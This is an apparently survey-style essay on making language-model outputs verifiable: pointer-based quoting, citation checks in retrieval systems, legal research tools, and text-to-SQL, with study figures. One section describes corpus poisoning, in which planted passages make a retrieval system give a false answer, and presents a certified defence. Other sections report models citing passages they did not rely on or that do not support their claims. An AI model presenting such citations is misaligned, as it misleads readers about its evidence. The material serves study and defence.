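A model cannot misspell a quotation if it writes only a pointer to the source text. *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) applies this idea to editing documents. The model writes a short program with one command that copies a range of lines from the original and another that inserts new text. A grammar ensures that the program is well formed, and deterministic software called a resolver replaces each copy command with the lines it refers to. Given correct programs, the resolver reproduced the intended document in all 482 test cases.

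Liu then shifted the line numbers at random by at most one. The share of exactly correct documents fell from 100% to 15.48%, although every copied line was still verbatim. Software can't detect such an error from the pointer alone, because the wrong number still points to a real line. It can detect a number beyond the end of the document. Liu's resolver can be set either to raise an error in that case or to substitute the nearest valid line, and a system that fails closed needs the error setting.

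In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages from those papers. Their best selector is a small classifier that labels each token of a passage as relevant or irrelevant, and software then displays the relevant stretches. The classifier had a word-level F1 of 53.6, compared with 48.7 for the best language model they tried. Human annotators had also marked about 65% of the words it selected, and it found about 45% of all the words they had marked.

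These figures come from only 20 queries and 100 passages, and the researchers, who did the annotation, found relevance difficult to judge. Still, the paper's description of its approach as "hallucination-free" is true only of the wording, since an answer can consist of genuine source sentences that do not address the question. The system converts each PDF to text before selecting anything, which drops figures and some formulas. Quotations therefore match the converted text, and their faithfulness to the PDF depends on the converter.

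### What Anthropic's Citations feature guarantees

Anthropic's documentation for its *Citations* feature describes a pointer design. Software divides plain text and PDF documents into sentences, and the model can cite one sentence or several in a row. The model writes its citations in an internal format, which software turns into the cited text and its location. Simon Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern earlier as "deterministic quoting", and notes that it took complex code to build.

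In the May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic states that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents" because software extracts the cited text. The guarantee is that the cited passage exists, but the passage may not support the claim. Citations to PDFs give only a page range, and scanned documents without extractable text cannot be cited.

According to Anthropic, a request that enables both Citations and structured outputs returns an error, because citations have to appear between pieces of text and a strict JSON schema leaves no room for them. Anthropic suggests instead asking the model for one cited line per field, such as "net_sales: 105", and then converting the lines into structured data. The API does not guarantee that every field gets a value or a citation, so the developer's code must check for both. If the developer leaves structured outputs off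 and asks for only JSON in the prompt, the request succeeds, but the response may contain few or no citations.

A designer who needs both guarantees can have the model quote by sentence number. Software numbers the sentences of the source, and the schema permits only those numbers in the quotation field. The model then has to choose an existing sentence, and the software inserts the text of that sentence.

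### Aligning the quotation afterwards

Software can also let the model write freely, then search the source for the quotation. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026) extracts facts from court decisions this way. The model copies out the evidence, and software finds it in the original and gives it an identifier that later steps can use. According to the paper, when an expression appears more than once, the copied text doesn't show which occurrence the model meant. Asking the model for character positions would avoid this, but models often get them wrong because of spaces, punctuation or different ways of counting.

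Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compared alignment with constrained copying. Their framework, FullCite, requires a document identifier and a verbatim snippet after every claim. They tested three strategies:

- **Prompting:** The model receives instructions to quote word for word, and no software enforces them.
- **Constrained decoding:** A state machine restricts the format and limits each snippet to text from the cited document. If generation fails, the model starts again, up to three times.
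- **Alignment:** The model writes freely. If a snippet does not match the cited document exactly, software replaces it with the most similar passage, provided that the similarity is at least 0.7.

The tests used two fairly small models and three sets of questions: ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields of expertise). Snippet-F1 measures how closely the quoted evidence matches a reference snippet:

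| Strategy | Model | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Qwen3-8B | 12.80 | 6.18 | 5.56 |
| Prompting | Gemma-3-12B | 12.42 | 28.84 | 16.01 |
| Constrained decoding | Qwen3-8B | 55.11 | 17.35 | 27.23 |
| Constrained decoding | Gemma-3-12B | 29.99 | 20.76 | 27.34 |
| Alignment | Qwen3-8B | 61.87 | 24.23 | 28.44 |
| Alignment | Gemma-3-12B | 41.80 | 20.90 | 30.13 |

Constrained decoding improved on prompting in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Gemma on BioASQ, where snippet-F1 fell from 28.84 to 20.76. Qwen produced better snippets on BioASQ but chose the right documents less often, and its document-level F1 fell from 58.08 to 43.37. Of the three datasets, only BioASQ came with its own evidence annotations. For the other two, a language model extracted the reference snippets and the researchers reviewed them.

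Alignment scored higher than constrained decoding in all six comparisons, though the gap was negligible for Gemma on BioASQ. One possible reason is that FullCite's constrained decoding rejects the whole answer when the model deviates slightly from the source, then restarts at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random. In Yeginbergen and colleagues' example, the model writes "culturally responsive" where the source has "culturally responsible learning environments". Constrained decoding would restart at that word, while alignment finds the original sentence. Štulc and Drchal's software would have masked the wrong word and let the model continue, so FullCite's results do not show that every copying constraint performs worse than alignment.

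After three failed retries, FullCite returns a fixed statement that it cannot answer from the documents. On ASQA this happened for 56.6% of questions under constrained decoding and 41.7% under alignment, compared with 0.2% under prompting. Neither constrained decoding nor alignment stopped the models from favoring documents near the start of the prompt. On BioASQ, which supplies five documents per question, more than 80% of citations went to the first two under every strategy.

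Alignment can also correct a quotation but leave the same error in the claim it supports. FullCite measures similarity as the number of distinct words that two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the source reads "Revenue in the North rose to 150 in the third quarter, before refunds." A model generates the claim that revenue fell and quotes the sentence with "fell" in place of "rose". The two versions share 10 of 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.83, so the software restores "rose" in the quotation but leaves the false claim unchanged. A designer can avoid this by having the claim checked whenever a correction changes a word.

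### A verbatim quotation next to a false claim

Now suppose the model copies the same sentence correctly but stops early. Its answer says that revenue in the North was 150 after refunds and quotes "Revenue in the North rose to 150 in the third quarter". The next words in the source are "before refunds", which would have shown that the claim is wrong. The sales table lists refunds of 45, so revenue after refunds was 105.

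All three designs allow this quotation. With a cursor, every token continues the source, and the model may close the span after "quarter" because a span can end at any character. A pointer to the first 53 characters is valid, and an alignment search finds an exact match. Like this one, verbatim quotations often don't fully support the claims they are attached to. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judging model rated only 36% of the claims that gpt-4.1-mini backed with verbatim quotations as fully supported by them.

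A designer can prevent this truncation by making the sentence the smallest unit the model can quote, as Anthropic's feature does by default. The quotation then includes "before refunds", so an attentive reader can see that it contradicts the claim, although the system still displays the claim. The rule does not help if the source puts the qualification in a separate sentence, such as "All figures are before refunds." Quoting whole paragraphs would include more of these qualifications, but not one in a footnote or in a definition ten pages earlier.

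## Requiring a citation for every claim

An answer usually contains more claims than quotations, and a reader who wants to check it needs to know which passage each claim is based on. Many systems therefore require a citation after every claim. Software can enforce that rule, but in a recent test even strong models often cited passages that supported only part of what they wrote.

### What software can enforce

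Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents before the model answers:

1. Software retrieves the passages that best match the question and gives each one an identifier.
2. The model reads the question and the passages and writes its answer as a series of claims.
3. After each claim, the model writes the identifiers of the passages that support it.
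4. Software rejects any claim whose citation is missing or invalid, and either removes the claim or asks the model to try again.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources to attach. Schreieder and colleagues found that 18% of the methods that use external sources work in this order, while 58% retrieve sources first.

Let *P* be the set of passages in the prompt and *Cᵢ* the set of passages cited for claim *i*. Software can enforce two conditions for every claim:

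*Cᵢ* ≠ ∅ and *Cᵢ* ⊆ *P*

If an answer is a list of items, a JSON schema can require each item to have both a text field and a citation field, as it does when a model quotes by sentence number. This guarantees a citation for every item but not for every claim, because a model can put two claims into one text field and cite a source for only one of them. Ordinary prose has no such items, so another model usually has to pick out the claims, and citation coverage becomes an estimate.

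The set *P* should contain the passages that reached the model, which may be fewer than the search returned. If software checks citations against the search results instead, it will accept a citation to a passage the model never received. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, describe a system that their own organisation develops, in which the software that packed passages into the prompt dropped the text containing the answer in 118 of 221 selected cases. After a repair, the text was kept in all 221.

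Suppose the model writes "Revenue in the North rose to 150 in the third quarter because of a new product line" and cites the sentence "Revenue in the North rose to 150 in the third quarter, before refunds." The citation is present, the source exists and the passage was in the prompt, so software accepts the claim. But the cited sentence does not mention a product line. The claim is also incomplete because it leaves out the refunds, and it may be irrelevant if the user asked for net sales. The reader, a reviewer or another model has to judge support, relevance and completeness.

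### The claim funnel

*Verifiable by Construction* measured how many claims pass each of these checks. Its system answers questions from four clinical guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A model wrote 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections. One asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the topic with a patient. All 14 models tested received the same passages from a single retrieval run, so differences between them do not come from the search. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

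Every answer then went through a "claim funnel":

- **Claims:** A language model keeps the sentences that state at least one checkable clinical claim.
- **Coverage:** Software checks whether a citation follows the claim. Each citation counts only for the nearest claim before it.
- **Verbatim match:** Software looks for the quotation in the cited section. It tolerates differences in capitals, symbols and formatting, and an ellipsis in the middle.
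- **Support:** A judging model sees only the question, the claim and its verbatim quotations. It decides whether they support the claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradict it.

The table gives the share of each model's claims that passed. The last two columns come from follow-up tests described below.

| Model | Has a citation (%) | Has a verbatim quotation (%) | Fully supported (%) | Supported after a search for missing evidence (%) | Fully supported with a stricter prompt (%) |
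|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 | 88.6 |
| gpt-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 | 88.2 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 | 82.7 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| gemini-3.6-flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 66.8 | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 78.6 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 | 68.7 |
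| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| claude-sonnet-5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 86.0 | 46.4 |
| glm-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 36.3 | 81.6 | 47.7 |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 | 45.8 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 | 30.9 |
| glm-4.7-flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 | 25.8 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 | 8.3 |

Many claims from the three weakest models fail before support is checked, because the models leave claims uncited, put all their citations at the end of the answer or misquote. The other eleven attach a verbatim quotation to at least 90% of their claims, but they differ widely in how often those quotations support the claims. Claude Opus 5 quotes as reliably as GPT-5.4, but its quotations fully support about half as many of its claims.

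Partial support accounts for nearly all of this gap. For Claude Opus 5, the judge rated 399 claims as partly supported by their quotations, two as unsupported and none as contradicted. Of these 401 claims, 347 added a detail that the quotation lacked. One advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and the purpose, not the week. Another 40 claims stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did, nine extended a statement to more patients, and five turned an association into a cause.

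Claude Opus 5 writes longer sentences than gpt-5-mini, and longer sentences contain more details that need support. Just over half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 11% of gpt-5-mini's. But even among claims of fewer than 25 words, only 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 80.9% of gpt-5-mini's.

These rates depend on the judging model, deepseek-v4-flash. Two of the researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations without seeing the model's verdicts. Their labels matched the verdicts in 91.4% and 88.6% of cases, and matched each other in 91.4%. Neither researcher rejected any of the 30 claims that the model had rated fully supported, but they accepted a few that it had rated lower. The true rates of full support are therefore probably somewhat higher than the table shows. Using a stricter judge, grok-4.3, lowered the rates but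 left a wide gap between gpt-5-mini and Claude Opus 5. Repeating the whole experiment twice gave Claude Opus 5 rates of 43.4% and 43.2%, both higher than the 37.1% from the first run.

### Recovering the missing evidence

A claim that goes beyond its quotation may still be faithful to the source, because the missing detail may appear elsewhere in what the model read. In a test of this, the judging model received all the sections from the prompt for each partially supported claim with an added detail. It had to copy out a span stating the missing detail, and software checked that the copy was verbatim. For Claude Opus 5, this succeeded in 316 of 345 cases, which raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%.

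Most of the added details were therefore in the guidelines, but the model had not quoted them. The 85.1% may be slightly too high, because the model that found each span also labeled it as sufficient.

The instruction to quote briefly was partly responsible. When the models were told instead to quote a passage that supports every point of the claim, quotations grew about a quarter longer and Claude Opus 5 reached 54.0%. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, the share with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. The share of all claims with full support fell for gpt-4.1-mini, which attached fewer verbatim quotations under the new prompt.

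Forcing verbatim copying would barely change these results for the stronger models. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check, and 99.5% matched character for character. For claude-haiku-4.5, 18.3% of claims had a citation but no verbatim quotation. If forced copying gave each of these claims a verbatim quotation, and those quotations supported their claims as often as the model's other quotations did (44.1%), the share of fully supported claims would rise by about 8 points, to 33%.

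For a model that already complies, enforcement would turn a high rate of compliance into a guarantee. The guarantee would hold even if the operator changed the model, the prompt or the type of document, and a program that uses the quotations would not have to handle occasional altered ones. Enforcement would also let a designer forbid ellipses, which the study's check accepted and which can hide a condition or a "not".

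The recovery test suggests that searching for missing evidence would be more useful than simply deleting every claim without full support. Deletion alone would remove almost two thirds of what Claude Opus 5 wrote, including many claims that the guidelines support. A system could instead search the retrieved sections for the missing evidence, attach it as a second quotation, judge the claim again, and delete the claim only if it still failed. A model would still make the final judgement, so this would improve the rate of support but not guarantee that every remaining claim is supported.

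The setting was favourable because the researchers wrote the questions from the guidelines and so knew that an answer existed. The study also did not measure whether the answers were clinically correct.

### Whether the model relied on the source

A model can cite a passage that supports a claim without having taken the claim from that passage. For example, a model that knows from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this first, then look for a passage that mentions Berlin and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. "Reliance" is a clearer name for the causal condition, since an answer can agree with a source that the model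 did not use.

The researchers tested whether a model relies on the passages it cites by planting text. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, first answered questions with citations to five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, into a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" adds no information, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 57% of cases if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% if the model had cited the passage for something else, and 12% if the passage was random.

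Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and subtracted how often it cites the same passage with nothing planted:

effect = P(cites the passage | phrase planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

For a relevant but uncited passage, the second term is zero because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. A model that always picks its most likely token then repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The subtraction matters a great deal for a passage that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited such passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in every case without them.

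In the main test, with relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and in 2.9% on a set about other web pages. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. When four words of that answer were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. Three versions of the model that other groups had trained to search for correct answers did no better, which is consistent with their training never having rewarded accurate citation.

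The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the models differ and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared. They also acknowledge another explanation, which is that a model may cite the passage because it was told to answer from the passages and the planted words are there. They have not checked by hand how often this applies.

A reader who only wants to confirm a claim needs a passage that supports it, whether or not the model relied on that passage. Reliance matters when the source changes. If the clerk corrects the North's refunds from 45 to 54, a model that uses the table will report net sales of 96, but one that has memorized an earlier report may still write 105 and cite the corrected row. A designer can test for this by changing values in the source and checking whether the answers change to match. Ozturk and Aydiner did this in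 five cases, and the answers matched the new values in all of them, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Ordinary generation cannot guarantee that a claim relies on the passage it cites, because everything in the prompt and the model's weights can influence each token. A system can come closer by choosing the passage first and showing the model only that passage while it writes the claim. This excludes the influence of other passages, but not of what the model learned in training. If the system searches for a source only after the answer is finished, that source cannot have influenced the answer.

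### How much text to cite

Designers also have to decide how long each citable passage should be. Of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 43% cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs and 12% cite sentences, though sentence-level citation is becoming more common. Shorter passages seem easier to check, but they may be harder for the model to cite correctly.

*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same long documents, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. A judging model scored the citations for each statement on precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited chunks that contain relevant information, and recall is whether the cited chunks together support the statement fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The harmonic mean of the two, F1, was lowest for chunks of one or two sentences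 and usually highest for chunks of four to eight.

A single cited sentence may not be enough to support a claim, as one of their examples shows. A statement about the family of a man named Alberic III needs support from the sentence that names him and later ones that describe the relationship. The model cites only the sentence that names him, which does not support the statement by itself, while a chunk containing the whole paragraph does.

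Comparing only statements that cite similar amounts of text, Wang and colleagues report that sentence-level citation misses gains of 2% to 97%. The largest of these figures are doubtful because the comparison is uneven. A statement that cites eight sentences needs one citation with eight-sentence chunks but eight with one-sentence chunks, so in the second case it is probably broader and harder to support. In a fairer test, they chose the best chunk size for each type of task on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. F1 rose by 16% to 30% compared with single sentences.

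Part of that gain comes from the scoring, since a long chunk counts as relevant if any sentence in it is. Wang and colleagues point out that recall does not have this bias and still fell at the largest sizes in most comparisons. This shows that very long chunks hurt, but not how much of the improvement over single sentences is real. Moving from single sentences to the best chunk size for citations had little effect on the answers themselves, changing their correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

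Sentence-level citation may save readers less time than it seems to, because models that had to cite single sentences sometimes cited about nine for one statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. The experiments did not measure how long people take to check citations of different lengths. A reasonable compromise is to let the model cite a paragraph and have software highlight the sentences that best match the claim. The highlighting can be wrong, but the reader still sees the surrounding text.

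### Legal research tools

Companies have used citations to sell legal research tools. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's tool to nearly zero. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these products in 2024 for their paper *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They used 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not select questions after seeing the results. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

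By this definition, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of them accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Many of the questions targeted known weaknesses, such as overruled cases and false premises, so the hallucination rates in everyday use may have been lower.

The advertised guarantee was true only in that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues observe that a tool citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that guarantee. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, it named a real case decided by another judge.

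Another answer applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the old standard. No court had overturned *Reynolds* itself, so software that rejects overruled cases would have accepted the citation. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* describes another error, in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

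*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real authority may not support a claim because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, date, type of court or stage of a case. A database can store some of these facts so that software can filter by them, but determining whether a decision stands for the proposition requires legal interpretation.

The products have changed since 2024. LLRX notes that the Stanford study predates Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. Newer tests have mixed results, partly because they measure different things. In October 2025, LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reported that legal and general AI systems were at least as accurate as lawyers at legal research. That comparison does not show how often the cited authorities supported the answers.

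In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined individual claims in answers from eight non-commercial research systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models, the newest being GPT-5. The 317 questions were about the EU's data protection law and a French-language civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

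A low error rate per claim can still affect many answers. One of the GPT-5 systems averaged 17.9 claims per answer on data protection law, and 1.5% of them were unsupported. If errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − 0.985^17.9, or about 24%. Das and colleagues found that the actual share was 20.1%.

Lawyers also continue to report problems with commercial tools. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study, a public defender said that Westlaw and Lexis AI often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in an April 2026 decision. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that another federal court reviewed filings in October 2026 whose author admitted taking propositions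 from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. It also cites a public tracker of court cases with AI hallucinations, which had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. These cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counts the accurate filings and the tracker is not limited to legal research tools.

### Outdated and planted sources

Even a citation that fully supports its claim depends on the quality of the cited document and on whether it is preserved. *Verifiable by Construction* notes that an answer can quote a guideline perfectly and still give old advice, because the guideline itself may be out of date. Ozturk and Aydiner describe a related problem, in which a system cites the right passage but someone later overwrites the document, so a reviewer can no longer see what the model read.

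Software can prevent some of this by storing a dated copy of every cited passage, showing the date next to the citation and excluding documents marked as replaced. The exclusion works only if someone keeps those marks up to date, and a document can become wrong without anyone replacing it.

Attackers can also change a system's answers by adding documents to the collection it searches, which is called corpus poisoning. Zou and colleagues demonstrated this in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) by writing passages that stated a false answer to a chosen question and that the search software would rank highly for it. Adding five such passages per question to a collection of millions made the model give the false answer about 90% of the time. Requiring citations would offer little protection, because the planted passage exists, was in the prompt and supports the claim.

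Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and software combines the answers, so one passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. In a simplified version, each passage gets one vote. If the leading answer has *a* votes, the runner-up has *b*, and an attacker can replace at most *m* of the passages, then the leading answer still wins if:

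*a* − *b* > 2*m*

The factor of two is needed because each replaced passage can take a vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up. With seven votes for 105, two for 150 and one abstention, the answer withstands two planted passages but not three. This is a guarantee by construction, provided the limit on *m* holds and the genuine passages lead to the right answer. The method suits short answers that a single passage can establish. An answer that combines facts from two passages gets no votes, and if a collection has only one genuine document on a subject, that document cannot outvote a planted one.

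## Answering from a database

If the facts are in a database, software can compute the answer from the stored values, so no one has to judge whether a cited passage supports the claim. In this approach, called text-to-SQL, the model writes only a query, usually in SQL, the standard database query language. The database runs the query exactly as written, but the query may not match what the user wanted to know.

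### From question to rows

A typical system works as follows:

1. Software selects the tables and columns that seem relevant and describes them in the prompt.
2. The model writes a query, sometimes under a grammar that allows only the names of real tables and columns.
3. Software checks the query, often with a command called EXPLAIN, which makes the database plan the query without running it.
4. The database runs the query through an account that can read data but not change it.
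5. The system returns the resulting rows, often with a sentence about them.

For net sales in the North in 2026-Q3, the model might write:

```sql
SELECT gross - refunds
FROM sales
WHERE region = 'North' AND quarter = '2026-Q3';
```

The database finds the row that meets both conditions and returns 105.

Selecting tables is trivial here but hard in a large organisation. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *DRL*, describe an insurance database with 168 tables, including at least seven unrelated ones with a column named status. Their software scores each table by the words it shares with the question, adds tables linked to the best matches, and keeps at most five. If it leaves out the right table, and the grammar allows only the selected names, the model cannot write the correct query and will write a different query that passes every check.

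To keep a query to valid names during generation, the parser has to track which tables, columns and temporary names are visible at each point in the query. *SQLoom* (2026) uses such a parser only to train a model, not when the model answers questions. Such training can raise the share of valid queries, but only a mask during generation or a check on the finished query guarantees that each one is valid.

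A grammar for SQL can also be too narrow. In *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling*, Chermsirivatana and MacCormick (2026) tested small Qwen2.5 models on 1,034 questions from Spider, a standard benchmark. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, their grammar corrected 28 answers but made 73 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 64.3% to 60.0%. The grammar did not allow IS NOT NULL, which tests whether a value is present, or outer joins, which keep rows that have no match in another table. Queries often need both to handle missing data correctly. The fault lay in this grammar rather than in constrained decoding, because Li and colleagues repaired a different SQL grammar and found that constrained decoding then improved accuracy on the same benchmark for every model they tested.

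A designer who cannot mask tokens can run EXPLAIN on the finished query and reject it if the command reports an error. This catches bad syntax, nonexistent columns and many type errors. Some errors, such as division by zero, appear only when the query runs.

### What the database guarantees

With these checks, every query that runs is valid SQL and refers only to tables and columns that exist. The returned rows are exactly what the database computes for that query from the data it holds at that moment. This assumes that the database software works and that ordinary code, not a model, delivers the rows, since a model can introduce errors when it puts them into a sentence. Logging the query and the time also helps, because later corrections to the data can change the result.

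*An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about 8.6 million crime records from Chicago. Its fullest version has a read-only database account, a prompt that forbids commands that change data, and a filter that rejects queries containing words such as DELETE. Only the read-only account guarantees that no query can alter the data, because a model can ignore the prompt and the filter catches only the words on its list.

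### One question with four faithful answers

Suppose a user asks for "second-quarter revenue in the North" in 2026. The quarter may be calendar or fiscal, as before, and revenue may mean gross or net sales:

| Reading | Row used | Calculation | Result (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar quarter, gross | 2026-Q2 | 120 | 120 |
| Calendar quarter, net | 2026-Q2 | 120 − 10 | 110 |
| Fiscal quarter, gross | 2026-Q3 | 150 | 150 |
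| Fiscal quarter, net | 2026-Q3 | 150 − 45 | 105 |

All four results are faithful to the data, and the highest is 43% above the lowest. Nothing in the table shows which one the user wants. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly the same example, a question about "total sales last quarter" put to a database with separate columns for gross and net sales.

A model can often guess well if the prompt includes the company's own definitions, but it can still misapply them. *EntSQL* (2026) tested models on business questions that came with long documents about the organisation's rules. Wrong filters caused 54.6% of the failures, and the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or business unit, caused another 14.4%.

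### Unknown values and missing rows

SQL marks an unknown value as NULL, and any sum or difference that involves NULL is also NULL. But the SUM function, which adds up a column, skips NULL values. Two formulas that look equivalent can therefore give different totals. For net revenue in 2026-Q3, the table contains:

| region | gross | refunds | gross − refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 | 45 | 105 |
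| South | 90 | NULL | NULL |
| **SUM** | **240** | **45** | **105** |

SUM(gross - refunds) adds up the last column and returns 105, which leaves out the South entirely. SUM(gross) - SUM(refunds) returns 240 − 45 = 195, which counts the South's sales but treats its refunds as zero. The true total is 195 minus the South's refunds, so 195 is right only if the South refunded nothing, and 105 only if it refunded everything it sold.

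Some safeguards make missing data harder to notice. The system that Mishra and colleagues describe looks for sums over columns that may contain NULL and rewrites them with COALESCE, which replaces NULL with a chosen value, here 0. In their example, an insurance policy whose claims all have unknown amounts gets a total of 0 instead of NULL. The rewritten query always returns a number, but in this case the number wrongly indicates that nothing was claimed.

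A safer query counts how many rows it could use:

```sql
SELECT SUM(gross - refunds)   AS net,
       COUNT(*)               AS rows_found,
       COUNT(gross - refunds) AS rows_used
FROM sales
WHERE quarter = '2026-Q3';
```

This returns a total of 105 and counts of 2 and 1. Because the counts differ, software can add a fixed warning that the total omits one row with an unknown value.

Unknown values also affect filters. A search for regions with refunds above 20 in 2026-Q3 returns only the North, and a search for refunds of 20 or less returns nothing. The South appears in neither result, because SQL keeps a row only if the condition is definitely true.

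When a whole row is missing, there is no NULL to show that data is absent. The sales table has no row for the South in 2026-Q2, so a query for regions without sales in that quarter would list the South. Concluding that the South had no sales relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the database does not record as false. The assumption is reasonable for a complete payroll, where anyone not listed is not an employee, but it may be wrong for the sales table, since the clerk may not have entered the figures yet. Software can distinguish a region with no sales from one with missing figures only if the company keeps another record, such as a list of the regions and quarters for which the figures are complete.

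A query can also miss rows that exist. Gong and colleagues describe a question about how many clients at a bank's Jesenik branch were women. The model's query looked for the gender "Female", which the database stores as "F", and also wrote the branch name differently from the database. It returned 0 instead of the correct 26. For columns with few distinct values, a grammar can prevent this by listing them, so that region can only be "North" or "South". For other columns, *PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) lets the model run small exploratory queries first, for example to learn that a database stores "California" as "CA".

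People who prepare the data may fill gaps before any query runs. In the Chicago database, Rao and colleagues replaced missing crime categories with "OTHER OFFENSE" and missing dates with the most frequent date in the same year. A count for that date then includes records with invented dates, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest.

### Queries that run but return the wrong result

Rao and colleagues compared two versions of their system, both using the model gpt-oss-120b. The simple version ran whatever query the model wrote. The full version first checked the query with EXPLAIN and sent any error message back to the model, which had up to three attempts. They tested four prompts, ran each one five times, and scored 96 questions per run.

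With the barest prompt, a third of the simple version's queries failed, mostly because the model left out the quotation marks that this database requires around upper-case column names. In the full version, 160 queries across all prompts failed the first check, but the model repaired every one on retry, so all of the final queries ran.

Even so, an average of four to six questions per run got a wrong result. For a question about how many districts reported a crime in each year, the query returned a single overall figure. For another, about which districts had no homicides, the query returned all 23 districts in the database, while the reference answer had 4. A condition that failed to match any homicide would produce this result, because every district would appear to have none.

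Repairing a query can also hide a problem. With the most basic prompt, the full version returned 6.4 wrong results per run and the simple version returned 4.8. This small difference is consistent with repair causing some queries to return a wrong answer when they would otherwise have failed visibly. Rao and colleagues do not report how many repaired queries were correct. Their counts of wrong results also depend on a judging model, which accepted 459 of the 676 results that differed from the reference, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

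The full version also had a filter to block irrelevant questions, but it rejected the same eight valid ones in every run. One was "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?", which contained none of the filter's approved action phrases. With the three more detailed prompts, the full version answered 86.8% of all questions correctly, and the simple version answered 92.2% correctly.

Other studies also find that few failures are visible ones. Mitra, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *GRIPS*, examined every wrong answer that a basic text-to-SQL system gave on two benchmarks and sorted them by where the error began:

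| Type of error | Example | Athletics tables (484 failures) | BIRD databases (153 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
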